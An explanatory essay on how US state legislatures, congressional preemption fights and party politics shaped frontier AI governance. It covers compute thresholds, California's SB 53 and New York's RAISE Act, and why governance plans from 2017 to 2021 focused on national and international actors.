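# State legislatures and party politics in US frontier AI governance, and why early plans did not expect them

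## What can a US state do about frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and carry on a conversation without a separate design for each task. A few companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and US law calls these companies frontier developers. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers who worried that later models could do great harm wrote about how to govern them. They mostly pictured national executives, international bodies and company leaders making the decisions. From 2024 on, much of the American fight over frontier AI took place in state legislatures, in a Congress that argued over whether to override them, and in election campaigns.

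A state can require a developer that does business there to disclose its safety practices, report dangerous incidents and protect employees who raise concerns, and it can fine a company that refuses. It cannot sign a treaty or run the country's export controls on chips. Congress could take away most of a state's powers over AI, but had not done so as of early December 2026.

### Which models a law covers

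A legislature that wants to regulate only frontier models needs a way to identify them, preferably before they are released. Lawmakers usually set a threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and regulate only models above it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act set it at 10^25. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the 10^26 figure in SB 53, its frontier AI law of that year.

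*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) made the fullest case for this measure. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and the cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model's design. Training costs also rise with compute, so a high threshold exempts small firms and universities. A developer that cuts its compute to stay below the threshold will generally get a weaker model.

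The threshold's weakness is that it measures risk only indirectly. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk, but each of those links is loose. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They would use the threshold only as a first filter for which models deserve a closer look, and would choose each model's safeguards based on tests of what it can do.

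The calculation itself is short. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of words in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to work out how the parameters should change, as the derivation in JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* shows. That gives a rule of thumb:

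training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, reported 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens for the company's largest model of that year, so:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Meta's own figure is the same, so its flagship model used a bit more than a third of the compute that would make it subject to a law with a 10^26 threshold. Meta would have had to train a model of that size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

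Compute estimates need an adjustment for "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on any one token. *Estimation*, the method notes of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training, counts only those parameters. A table in *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, lists a model called Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, trained on 17 trillion tokens. It has about as many parameters as Meta's model but took roughly one twenty-ninth of the compute.

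A standard laptop would need about three million years to perform 10^26 operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres a few years ago, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Ten thousand of them would take about a year to reach 10^26, and in practice two or three times that, because chips in large training runs spend much of the time waiting for data. Heim and Koessler estimate the computing cost at about $70 million, assuming cheap chip rental and excluding staff and experiments.

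GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model estimated to exceed it was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. The report projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a range from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. If that is roughly right, a fixed threshold that at first covered only the largest models of one or two companies will cover many more, and legislatures will have to raise it or accept a much broader law. There is also an argument for lowering it, because as training methods improve, developers can build an equally dangerous model with less compute.

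These are outsiders' estimates, and some are imprecise. For Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model of 2025, Epoch AI gave a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, which straddles the threshold. Whether a law covers a model can therefore depend on a number that only its developer knows for sure.

There is also a dispute about which training compute to count. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only the main training run, partly because later fine-tuning usually added only around 1% to the total. California's law also counts later stages, including reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). California's choice now looks safer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute in the main run for GPT-5 than for the model before it, so counting only that run could miss some of the most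 advanced models.

### State power and its reach

US states can regulate business and safety without federal permission. They have a general power to legislate for their residents' health, safety and welfare, whereas Congress must rely on a power listed in the Constitution, usually the power to regulate interstate commerce. A valid federal law on the same matter can override a state law, and a court can strike down a state law that breaches the Constitution, for instance by restricting speech or placing too heavy a burden on interstate trade.

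A state's law can bind a company that operates in the state or sells to people there, wherever the company has its headquarters. This matters more for frontier AI than for a business such as a restaurant, because an AI developer trains one large model and offers it everywhere. The developer could follow one safety procedure for Californians and another for everybody else, but it would gain little by doing so, and anyone can read a safety document that it publishes for California. A single large state can therefore change conduct nationwide. Governor Gavin Newsom of California made this point when he signed SB 53, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes him on the state's role in shaping AI policies "beyond our borders".

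Companies see the same fact as a problem. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a Washington panel held on 1 December 2026. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, pointed to online safety laws that make a service verify users' ages while restricting the personal data it could use to do so. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, replied in effect that states are where the country tries things out. But he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. He has also proposed a Utah bill on AI companies' safety protocols, which suggests that he doesn't expect Washington to act soon.

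States can also stop local governments from setting their own rules. California's SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, according to the bill summary at Plural Policy.

### How a bill becomes state law

SB 53 is a useful example because it followed an ordinary legislative path. In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is called its author, and SB 53's author was the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. "Sponsor" often means an outside organisation, typically an advocacy group, that proposed the bill, helped draft it and argues for it at hearings.

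Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025 and the Senate passed it on 28 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*. The bill then went through three committees in the other chamber, the Assembly. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* records votes of 12–0 in the judiciary committee, 9–0 in the privacy committee and 11–1 in appropriations, which reviews what bills will cost the state. Appropriations first put SB 53 on its "suspense file", a holding list where many expensive bills fail, and released it with amendments nine days later. The full Assembly passed it on 12 September.

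The Assembly had changed the text, so the Senate had to vote again. It approved the changes 29 to 8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, completing a process that took less than nine months.

Newsom could have vetoed SB 53 instead of signing it. A two-thirds vote in both chambers overrides a veto, but California's legislature has not overridden one for decades, so a governor's objections carry great weight while legislators draft a bill. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) reads SB 53 as Wiener's attempt to pursue similar goals through disclosure.

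In New York, the governor and the legislature's leaders often negotiate changes to a bill after both chambers have passed it. The governor then signs the original bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass the agreed changes, called chapter amendments, in a second bill in its next session. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law, on these terms in December 2025, so the text the legislature passed in June 2025 is a poor guide to what developers must do.

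Anyone who tries to reduce risk through a bill of this kind has a theory of impact, which is an account of how their work is supposed to reduce risk and whose decisions that depends on. A researcher might expect that her report will persuade a senator to write an incident-reporting rule, that the governor will sign it, that developers will then report near misses, and that other developers will avoid repeating them. Each step depends on a decision, and each decision has a venue, an institution with the authority to make it, so the theory can fail at any step.

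Legislators who vote on AI bills also have to win elections, so super PACs can try to influence them. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, for example on advertisements against a bill's author, but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.

### When federal law displaces state law

Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption, and much of the argument in Congress has been about which kind of preemption to adopt. In a hypothetical case, a state requires developers to report a serious incident within 24 hours, and Congress then passes a law that gives them 72.

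If Congress chose floor preemption, the 72 hours would be a minimum standard. The state's 24-hour rule would survive because it is stricter, while another state's 96-hour rule would be preempted. The Clean Water Act similarly lets states set pollution standards that are stricter than the federal ones but not weaker, as ChangeLab Solutions notes. Lawyers call a clause that preserves stricter state laws a savings clause.

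Ceiling preemption would bar states from going further than the federal rule. The 24-hour deadline would fall, and developers everywhere would have 72 hours.

A moratorium bans states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set period, and Congress can pass one without writing any AI rules itself. In the example, the state could not enforce its 24-hour deadline, and there might be no 72-hour deadline either, so a developer might not have to report to anyone until the ban ended. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Congress can also set federal rules and block state laws for a limited time. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) proposed a regulatory framework that would preempt state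 laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

When Congress passes a law that does not mention state rules, courts decide whether it displaced them by implication. *Federal Preemption* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) sets out the tests. Under field preemption, a state law fails if federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for the states. Under conflict preemption, it fails if a company cannot obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. In the invented case, a developer can obey both by reporting within 24 hours, so its lawyers would have to argue obstruction. They could argue that Congress chose 72 hours to give engineers time to find out what had happened before reporting it, and they might win. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) lists cases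 in which the Supreme Court found that a state law frustrated a uniform federal system or a ceiling that Congress had intended.

In November 2026, Trahan moved towards floor preemption, a compromise that is harder to apply than it sounds. Her outline for a revised FRONTIER Act, the bill that she and Obernolte had introduced in July, would let state laws stand if they are more protective than the federal one. It is easy to tell which of two deadlines is stricter, but laws can also differ in what they cover. If a state required reports within 24 hours but only for incidents in which someone dies, while the federal law allowed 72 hours but also covered near misses, neither would plainly be more protective. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists who would decide such cases among the open questions about the bill.

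### Timeline

- 2017–2021: Researchers publish early plans for governing advanced AI.
- October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- September 2024: Governor Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- June 2025: New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act.
- 1 July 2025: The US Senate votes 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
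- August 2025: Leading the Future, a super PAC with backers in the AI industry, launches.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365 on state AI laws.
- December 2025: Governor Hochul signs the RAISE Act.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- 20 March 2026: The White House publishes a legislative framework for AI.
- June 2026: Obernolte and Trahan propose a three-year preemption of state laws.
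- 1 July 2026: The Federal Trade Commission votes to seek comment on a policy statement about state AI laws.
- 23 July 2026: Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win majorities in both houses of Congress, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate by the count of Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
- 19 November 2026: Trahan publishes an outline that changes the FRONTIER Act to floor preemption.

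## Who did the governance plans of 2017 to 2021 expect to make the decisions?

The early plans for governing advanced AI came from a small circle of people. Many of them worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University centre that studied large-scale threats to humanity, or at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group inside it. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours turned their thinking into job advice for people who wanted careers with a large social impact. Most of the writers had national governments, companies and international bodies in mind, though one also picked out California as a state that might matter. Several foresaw political trouble over AI, which they expected to come from a frightened public, lost jobs or industry propaganda. Their discussions of politics don't mention a split between Democrats and Republicans over safety rules for AI developers.

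These people also read each other's drafts. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directed the Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote or co-wrote about half of the texts discussed here. He commented on the career guide that Miles Brundage wrote for 80,000 Hours, and Brundage commented on Dafoe's research agenda. The texts are therefore not independent opinions, and a gap they all share may have come from a single conversation.

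### The deciders they named

In his 2017 *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, Brundage, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, divided AI policy into short-term and long-term problems. The short-term problems, such as liability for driverless cars and biased algorithms, already existed. The long-term problems, including unsafe superhuman systems and instability between countries, would arise only, or mostly, with far more advanced AI. He thought the long-term problems probably mattered more and estimated that they received less than a tenth of the work on AI policy.

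For readers who wanted to carry out long-term policy, he suggested the executive and legislative branches of prominent countries, the United Nations, the European Commission and the leading companies. His American examples were all federal. They were the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress, where he thought an analyst on a relevant committee might be particularly useful. He was unsure where the best place to work would be, because that depended on which policies people proposed in the years ahead, so he told readers to build skills and connections and be ready to take opportunities.

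A year later, Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, set out a much broader research agenda, covering the whole field. He defined the field's problem as devising "global norms, policies, and institutions" for advanced AI. He wanted researchers to study firms, governments, publics and scientists, and he thought international security might be the most important subject. To motivate the work, he imagined a leading AI lab that expects a big push to give it superhuman ability in fields such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy within 6 to 24 months. He then asked what advice to give labs, governments, NGOs and the public, and what international arrangements would keep firms and countries from racing each other.

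Dafoe included four kinds of international body among the possible answers to an AI race. The weakest would set safety standards, so that everyone knew what counted as compliance. The second, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency or the World Trade Organization, would also check compliance and authorise countries to impose sanctions. The third could enforce the rules itself. The strongest would be a global authority with a monopoly on the dangerous technology, as American planners had proposed for atomic energy in 1946.

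Some of the agenda's measures later appeared in state law. Dafoe listed incentives and protections for whistleblowers among the arrangements that might prove necessary, depending on how hard it was to make advanced AI safe. He didn't specify which government would enact them. An American legislator could have based a state bill on that item, but nothing in the agenda's chapters on politics suggested starting with state legislatures.

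*AI Governance* (Dafoe 2020) gives the clearest account from the period of how research of this kind was supposed to do good. It describes two stages. Researchers first build up what Dafoe called assets, such as technical solutions, strategic insights, and competent advisers with credibility and connections. Later, somebody facing an important decision uses those assets to make it well. Dafoe guessed that about 80% of the value of AI governance research lay in assets other than the written findings, such as trained people and a larger network.

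He named the people who might face those decisions as "AI researchers, activists, public intellectuals, CEOs, generals, diplomats, or heads of state". The list includes generals and diplomats but no legislators, regulators, governors or judges, which gives some idea of who he pictured making the decisions. This is weak evidence, because he was giving examples in passing, activists often work by putting pressure on legislators, and elsewhere in the essay he discussed tax law, antitrust and other ordinary policy. But his longest example fits the same picture. It is the failed attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946, from which he concluded that experts need trusted access to the people with power "in the room".

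Some people in the circle argued for working on American policy. In 2019, 80,000 Hours published a case for careers in US AI policy and hired Niel Bowerman as its specialist on the subject. In the summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good they can, 80,000 Hours called the US government a likely "key actor" in how advanced AI is developed and used. It argued that governments could help cause or prevent a race to the bottom on safety, and that hundreds of people could usefully build expertise for such work. It had consulted three senior US government officials, three federal employees working on science and technology, three congressional staffers, several outside advisers, researchers at AI labs and experts at foundations, but mentioned no one from a state government.

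*AI Policy Levers* (2021), by Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and colleagues, went furthest into the machinery of American government. The authors asked how the US government might influence AI, given its national security concerns, and ranked ten tools by how likely it was to use them for that purpose:

1. federal research spending
2. restrictions on foreign investment
3. export controls
4. visa vetting
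5. extended visa pathways
6. secrecy orders
7. screening of research before publication
8. the Defense Production Act
9. antitrust enforcement
10. the "born secret" doctrine, under which some information counts as classified from the moment somebody creates it

All ten are federal tools. That is weak evidence that Fischer and colleagues overlooked the states, because they had asked about the federal government and national security. Their choice of that question is stronger evidence. Dafoe's 2019 slides describe an earlier stage of the project, on which he worked with Fischer, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe. They then also planned to ask what influence AI companies had over the US government. Even in that broader version, they wanted to study a contest between companies and the federal government.

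### What they wrote about the states

Only one passage, in Brundage's guide, comes close to a forecast about the states. In his advice on short-term policy, he wrote that for people who wanted the largest impact, jobs in local and state government were mainly a way to gain experience. He made an exception for especially prominent jurisdictions, such as California, because they "may set examples for other states or federal governments".

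This is serious evidence against the claim that nobody expected the states to play a role. Brundage named the right state, California, and said it could have influence if other legislatures copied its laws. He did not mention the more direct way, in which developers apply California's rules nationwide even if no other state adopts them.

The passage on California appears among the short-term jobs, in a part of the guide that opens with policy on autonomous weapons. Brundage put the risks from highly advanced AI under long-term policy, where he listed national governments, international bodies and companies, but not California. A reader who cared mainly about catastrophic risk would have come away with a plan to work in Washington, Brussels or a company. The guide does raise the idea that a state might set an example, but Brundage didn't connect that idea to catastrophic risk.

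The version of the guide now online recommends a post from 2022, so 80,000 Hours has edited it since it first appeared, and any single sentence may have been added or changed later. Much of the text appears to date from 2017, including a remark that OpenAI had not existed two years earlier.

States also appear in the circle's work on public opinion. *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reported a survey of 2,000 Americans, and *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, also by Zhang and Dafoe, presented results from it to an academic conference. Respondents were asked how far they trusted various institutions, including state governments, to develop and manage AI in the public interest. They put state governments roughly level with the federal government and the United Nations, behind university researchers, the military and tech companies other than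 Facebook. Including the states as one more institution that people might or might not trust with AI was far from expecting them to write the first American statutes on frontier models.

In the forum discussion of the 2019 case for US policy careers, a reader asked whether similar work in the European Union might be valuable. The reply was that it probably would be, but that few if any of the very top AI companies were based there, apart from DeepMind in the United Kingdom, which was soon to leave the EU. If a government's importance depends on which companies it can reach, California's state government should have ranked near the top, since Google, Facebook and OpenAI were based there, but the exchange covered only the EU and Britain.

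### Backlash, doubt and party politics

Domestic politics usually had a small place in these plans. Dafoe's 2019 slide deck, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, listed "Fearful backlash; clumsy policy" among the political challenges from near-term AI, under domestic politics, after job losses and inequality, surveillance, and influence. In a note on a later version of the slide, he connected domestic trouble to international rivalry, adding that competition makes many of these problems worse, especially security competition between great powers.

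In the 2018 agenda, Dafoe wrote that public opinion had driven technology policy before, and he gave bans on genetically modified crops and nuclear energy as examples. His main example was Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. American intelligence agencies already knew about Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower's administration tried to persuade the public that the launch was insignificant. The public was alarmed anyway, and within months the country had reoriented its technology policy and created the research agency now called DARPA. Dafoe took this as evidence that public opinion can move against the wishes of officials who know more.

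He then asked what public reactions might lead to "overly reactive policy and regulation", and whether regulating AI or taxing AI companies could become a target of political campaigns, as already seemed to be happening in Europe. With the second question, Dafoe anticipated a good deal of what happened in American elections, but he gave it only one sentence near the end of a short section and did not answer it. He worried mainly that a scared public would push government into bad rules. He gave less thought here to the possibility that organised opponents would stop governments from making rules at all.

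The agenda comes closer to party politics in its discussion of jobs. A footnote cites research that linked exposure to automation with support for Donald Trump in the 2016 election, and with support for nationalist and radical-right parties in Europe. In that research, automation changes how people vote because it threatens their work. A voter angry about that threat could still have no view on whether a developer must publish its safety procedures.

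Polarisation comes up again in the 2020 essay, where Dafoe suggested that social media had arguably made political communities more polarised and less attached to agreed facts. He reasoned that if the advanced democracies became worse at deliberating, they would be less likely to govern advanced AI well. He treated polarisation as something that would weaken governments before they got to AI, and did not discuss whether the parties might divide over AI safety itself.

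The survey could have been an early test of that. In its summary of the results, the Future of Humanity Institute reported that the authors expected the public to gain influence over a debate that industry and governments then dominated. In his slides on the findings, Dafoe described the people most concerned about AI as disproportionately female, poorer, less educated and without experience in computer science, but did not include party in the description. The survey also gave little reason to look to any legislature, because respondents trusted tech companies and nonprofits more than government bodies to regulate the technology, according to MIT Technology Review's *Americans want to regulate AI but don't trust anyone to do it*.

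The most developed prediction of political conflict came from outside Oxford. In 2018 Seth Baum, who directs an American think tank called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, wrote a paper on how people might use doubt about superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) as a political tool. *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, the institute's summary of his follow-up paper, suggests that companies might spread such doubt to avoid regulation, and researchers might do so to protect their funding.

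Baum drew on the example of the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s promoted doubt about the science linking smoking to cancer so that governments would have no good reason to regulate it. Fossil fuel companies later did the same with global warming. Baum thought AI companies could use the same tactic if regulation threatened their profits, and that they would be unusually good at it. They employ many of the experts the public would want to hear from, and some also run the search engines and social networks through which people get their information. Experiments also can't settle the argument about superintelligence before a superintelligent system exists, and by then it might be too late.

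He hedged the forecast. In 2018 he saw only hints of politically motivated doubt, and nothing on the scale of the tobacco campaigns. Much of the scepticism came from computer scientists who remembered earlier decades when grand promises about AI had failed and funders had cut their grants. He also thought companies might instead express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and head off regulation.

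Baum came close to predicting a party divide when he looked at political donations. He noted that employees of AI companies gave mainly to Democrats, while the companies themselves had recently shifted their giving towards Republicans. He also cited a survey of 600 technology entrepreneurs who held mostly liberal views but opposed government regulation. He used this evidence to judge whether companies would fund campaigns to spread doubt. He did not argue that Democrats and Republicans would take opposite sides on AI risk, although climate change, one of his main comparisons, had already divided them. He forecast that industry would lead the effort to spread doubt, with help from ideological opponents of regulation.

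Baum did not give voters a large part either. His follow-up paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), lists the people who matter in approximate order of importance: groups that might build superintelligence, institutions that fund or regulate the work, corporations, prominent commentators and, last, the general public. He considered the public's significance "not well established at this time". He expected governments to act as regulators and did not distinguish state governments from national ones.

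The table compares the texts. "Absent" means that a text does not include the subject among the actors or political problems it sets out.

| Text | Deciders named | US states | Party conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage, career guide, 2017 | National executives and legislatures, UN, European Commission, companies | Played down, with California flagged as an exception | Absent |
| Dafoe, research agenda, 2018 | Firms, governments, publics, researchers, international bodies | Absent from the chapters on politics | Campaigns over AI regulation flagged as a question; no party split over safety |
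| *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* and Baum's earlier paper, 2018 | AI developers, funders and regulators, companies, commentators, the public | Absent | Industry-led doubt flagged; no party split |
| Dafoe, slides, 2019 | US government, AI companies, great powers | Absent | "Fearful backlash" flagged; parties absent |
| Zhang and Dafoe, survey, 2019 | Universities, the military, companies, governments, UN | Included among the institutions people rated | Absent from Dafoe's profile of worried respondents |
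| 80,000 Hours, case for US careers, 2019 | US government and other governments | Absent from the summary | Absent from the summary |
| Dafoe, theory of impact, 2020 | Researchers, activists, public intellectuals, CEOs, generals, diplomats, heads of state | Absent | Polarisation flagged as a general risk |
| *AI Policy Levers*, 2021 | Federal government | Absent from the ten levers | Outside its question |

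### Why they looked where they did

These writers worried most about a race. A developer that fears losing to a rival has a reason to skip safety work, and the fear is harder to calm if the rivals are countries with armies. In a podcast interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world ...* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Dafoe argued that perception alone can start a race. If one government believes that another considers AI strategic, it has to plan for how the other will behave, whatever it thinks of the technology. His example was Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Putin made it off the cuff while giving Russian students feedback on their science projects, but it spread around the world as if it were a statement of policy.

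If that is the main problem, it makes sense to look to presidents, generals and diplomats. California cannot negotiate with Russia or China, and a state law that slowed American developers might even make the federal government more anxious about falling behind. The early writers focused on national governments because of how they saw the risk. They gave less attention to a more ordinary problem that a state can do something about, in which a company releases a dangerous model at home and no law requires it to tell anyone what precautions it took.

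Training and reading also drew researchers' attention to relations between great powers. Dafoe had written his doctorate on great-power politics, peace and war, and he told Wiblin and Harris in an interview that many in his group had read closely about the 1946 plans for international control of atomic energy. People who come to a new subject from the study of war tend to notice the parts of it that resemble war. Dafoe knew of this danger in general terms, and in the same interview he urged social scientists to let the question guide their research and not to study only what their usual methods could handle.

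The plans probably overlooked state legislatures because most people who think about national security and technology, in Britain or the United States, treat Washington as the place where decisions about them are made. Being in Oxford may also have mattered a little, since a British research group with an international membership would naturally study global institutions and was less likely to meet state legislators. But Dafoe had taught at Yale, and location can't explain why 80,000 Hours, which interviewed people in Washington for its American guide, reported no conversations with state officials.

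Time horizons had a more complicated effect. Brundage thought it would probably be years before carrying out long-term AI policy, rather than researching it, became especially important. On that view, it made more sense to train people who could move to wherever decisions ended up being made than to follow bills in any particular legislature. Dafoe relied on a survey in which the typical AI expert gave roughly a 10% chance of AI outperforming humans at every task within a decade, and about 25% within two decades. He wrote that domestic and mass politics were generally less relevant if general AI arrived within ten years, presumably because public opinion would have too little time to form and change policy.

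If AI came slowly, the details of domestic politics were too far off to study, and if it came fast, they would hardly matter. The early texts offered little guidance for the case in between, where progress was quick enough to make AI a live political issue but slow enough for a bill to go through committee. State legislators took up frontier AI in those conditions, about six years after Dafoe published his agenda, when models were good enough to alarm them but nobody had yet built a machine that outperformed humans at everything.

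In the 2020 essay, Dafoe predicted that any attempt to write a blueprint for the international control of AI many years in advance was "almost guaranteed to fail", and he recommended investing in people who could adapt once the details were known. He was writing about negotiations between countries, but the advice applies at least as well to domestic politics.

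## Why did US statutes on frontier AI come from state legislatures?

States passed the first American statutes on frontier AI mainly because Congress passed none, and because a few state legislators who wanted such laws belonged to the party that controlled their state's government. It also helped that many leading developers were based in California and that advocacy groups could draft bills. Only California and New York had enacted frontier safety laws by the end of 2025, so it is hard to tell how much each cause mattered.

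### The federal attempts

In September 2023 the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began holding nine closed meetings called AI Insight Forums, at which company heads, researchers, unions and civil rights groups briefed senators. He ran them with one other Democrat and two Republicans. In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap in which they called for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research. They left committees to write bills on most other subjects, including the risks from the most capable models. Congress did not go on to pass a statute on frontier AI.

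*From Proposals to Enactment*, a study of AI bills in Congress, found that only 4.23% reached any final outcome. *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, by Khan, Akengin and colleagues, found that states were enacting AI laws at eight times the federal rate. Congress enacts only a few per cent of the bills its members introduce on any subject, so these figures don't show a special reluctance to regulate AI. A frontier AI law would have needed support from both parties in 2023 and 2024, when Republicans held the House and Democrats held the Senate. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, the tactic of prolonging debate to prevent a vote.

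President Biden acted without Congress. His Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Fischer and colleagues had included that act in their 2021 list of federal tools. Companies training models above 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about:

- their training plans
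- how they protected a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous

A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report those clusters.

These duties gave officials information but no power to stop a release. They also depended on the sitting president, who could revoke the order alone but could not repeal a statute that way. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The order had lasted just under 15 months.

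California's legislature passed SB 1047, the first state bill, in August 2024, while Biden's executive order was still in force, so Trump's revocation of the order can't have caused it. Wiener introduced SB 53 thirteen days before the revocation, but he could expect it because Trump had campaigned on repealing the order. After the revocation, supporters of state laws could say that no federal rule required developers to report their safety tests.

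Fiefia, the Utah Republican, argued at the December 2026 panel that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted, according to Keith. Neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Congress's inaction is part of the explanation, but it left all fifty states free to act, and only a few passed frontier laws.

### How few state AI laws concern frontier models

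The best-known count of state AI bills comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which wants Congress to override state AI laws. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) counted 1,134 bills introduced and 131 enacted in 2025. The figures come from a National Conference of State Legislatures list last updated on 10 July, so they leave out SB 53 and everything else California enacted that autumn.

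Other counts differ because they include different things. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 1,208 bills and 144 laws for all of 2025, up from 634 and 99 in 2024 (*2025 State of State AI Policy*). Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 159 AI laws in 2025 and another 109 by 1 July 2026. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), in *The State of State AI*, counted 210 bills in 42 states after excluding those that merely mention AI, set up task forces or change criminal law.

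Very few of these bills concern frontier models. Gluck and colleagues found that 2.9% of the bills they tracked, about six or seven, concerned frontier or foundation models. They found these bills in California, New York, Rhode Island, Michigan and Illinois.

Frontier safety laws are an even smaller share of enacted laws. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) sorted the 136 laws states had enacted by 21 November. Of these, 110 put no requirements on private companies that develop AI or use it in their business. Sixty-five dealt with deepfakes. Most of the 26 that regulated companies covered something narrow, such as health insurers' use of AI or chatbots that pose as nurses. SB 53 was the only frontier safety law among them. Hochul signed a second, the RAISE Act, in December, so frontier laws made up a little over 1% of the year's total.

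CCIA's report warned that if every state passed two or three AI laws a year, the conflicts between them would eventually fragment the national market. A company that sells AI tools to hospitals and insurers in many states might have some reason to worry about that. The 131 laws are very weak evidence of the burden on a frontier developer, because almost none of them regulate the training or testing of its models.

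### What set California and New York apart

Democrats controlled both chambers and the governorship in California and New York, so they could pass bills without Republican votes. Research on AI bills in general provides some evidence that party control matters. In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) studied 181 bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. They used event-history models to estimate how likely a state was to adopt an AI law in a given year, based on its economy, politics and neighbours.

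Parinandi and colleagues found that states under full Democratic control were more likely to adopt AI laws, though the result passed only a loose test of statistical significance. States were less likely to adopt them when unemployment or inflation was high, which the researchers suggest is because legislators didn't want to look careless about jobs. None of these estimates is secure, because 27 laws are too few for a model with about fifteen explanatory variables. The inflation result is especially doubtful. It uses the national rate, which is the same for every state in a given year, so it could reflect anything else that changed over that period.

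They also analysed more than 1,700 votes by individual legislators from 32 roll calls. They estimated that a Democrat had a 99.8% chance of voting for an AI bill that protected consumers, and a Republican had an 84% chance. They found no clear party difference on other AI bills, most of which promoted economic development. The parties had started to diverge, but most Republicans still voted for consumer protection bills that reached the floor. None of these votes concerned a frontier safety bill.

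Newer studies cover more bills. Kim's 2025 doctoral dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, analysed over 600 bills from 2017 to 2025 and found that a bill was significantly more likely to pass if its sponsor was politically aligned with both the legislature and the governor, which favours sponsors like Wiener. Khan and colleagues studied 1,419 bills from 2017 to 2026 in two stages and found that support across party lines was decisive for enactment, while referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a floor vote. The findings on party are compatible, since a sponsor from the majority party can also win votes from the minority party.

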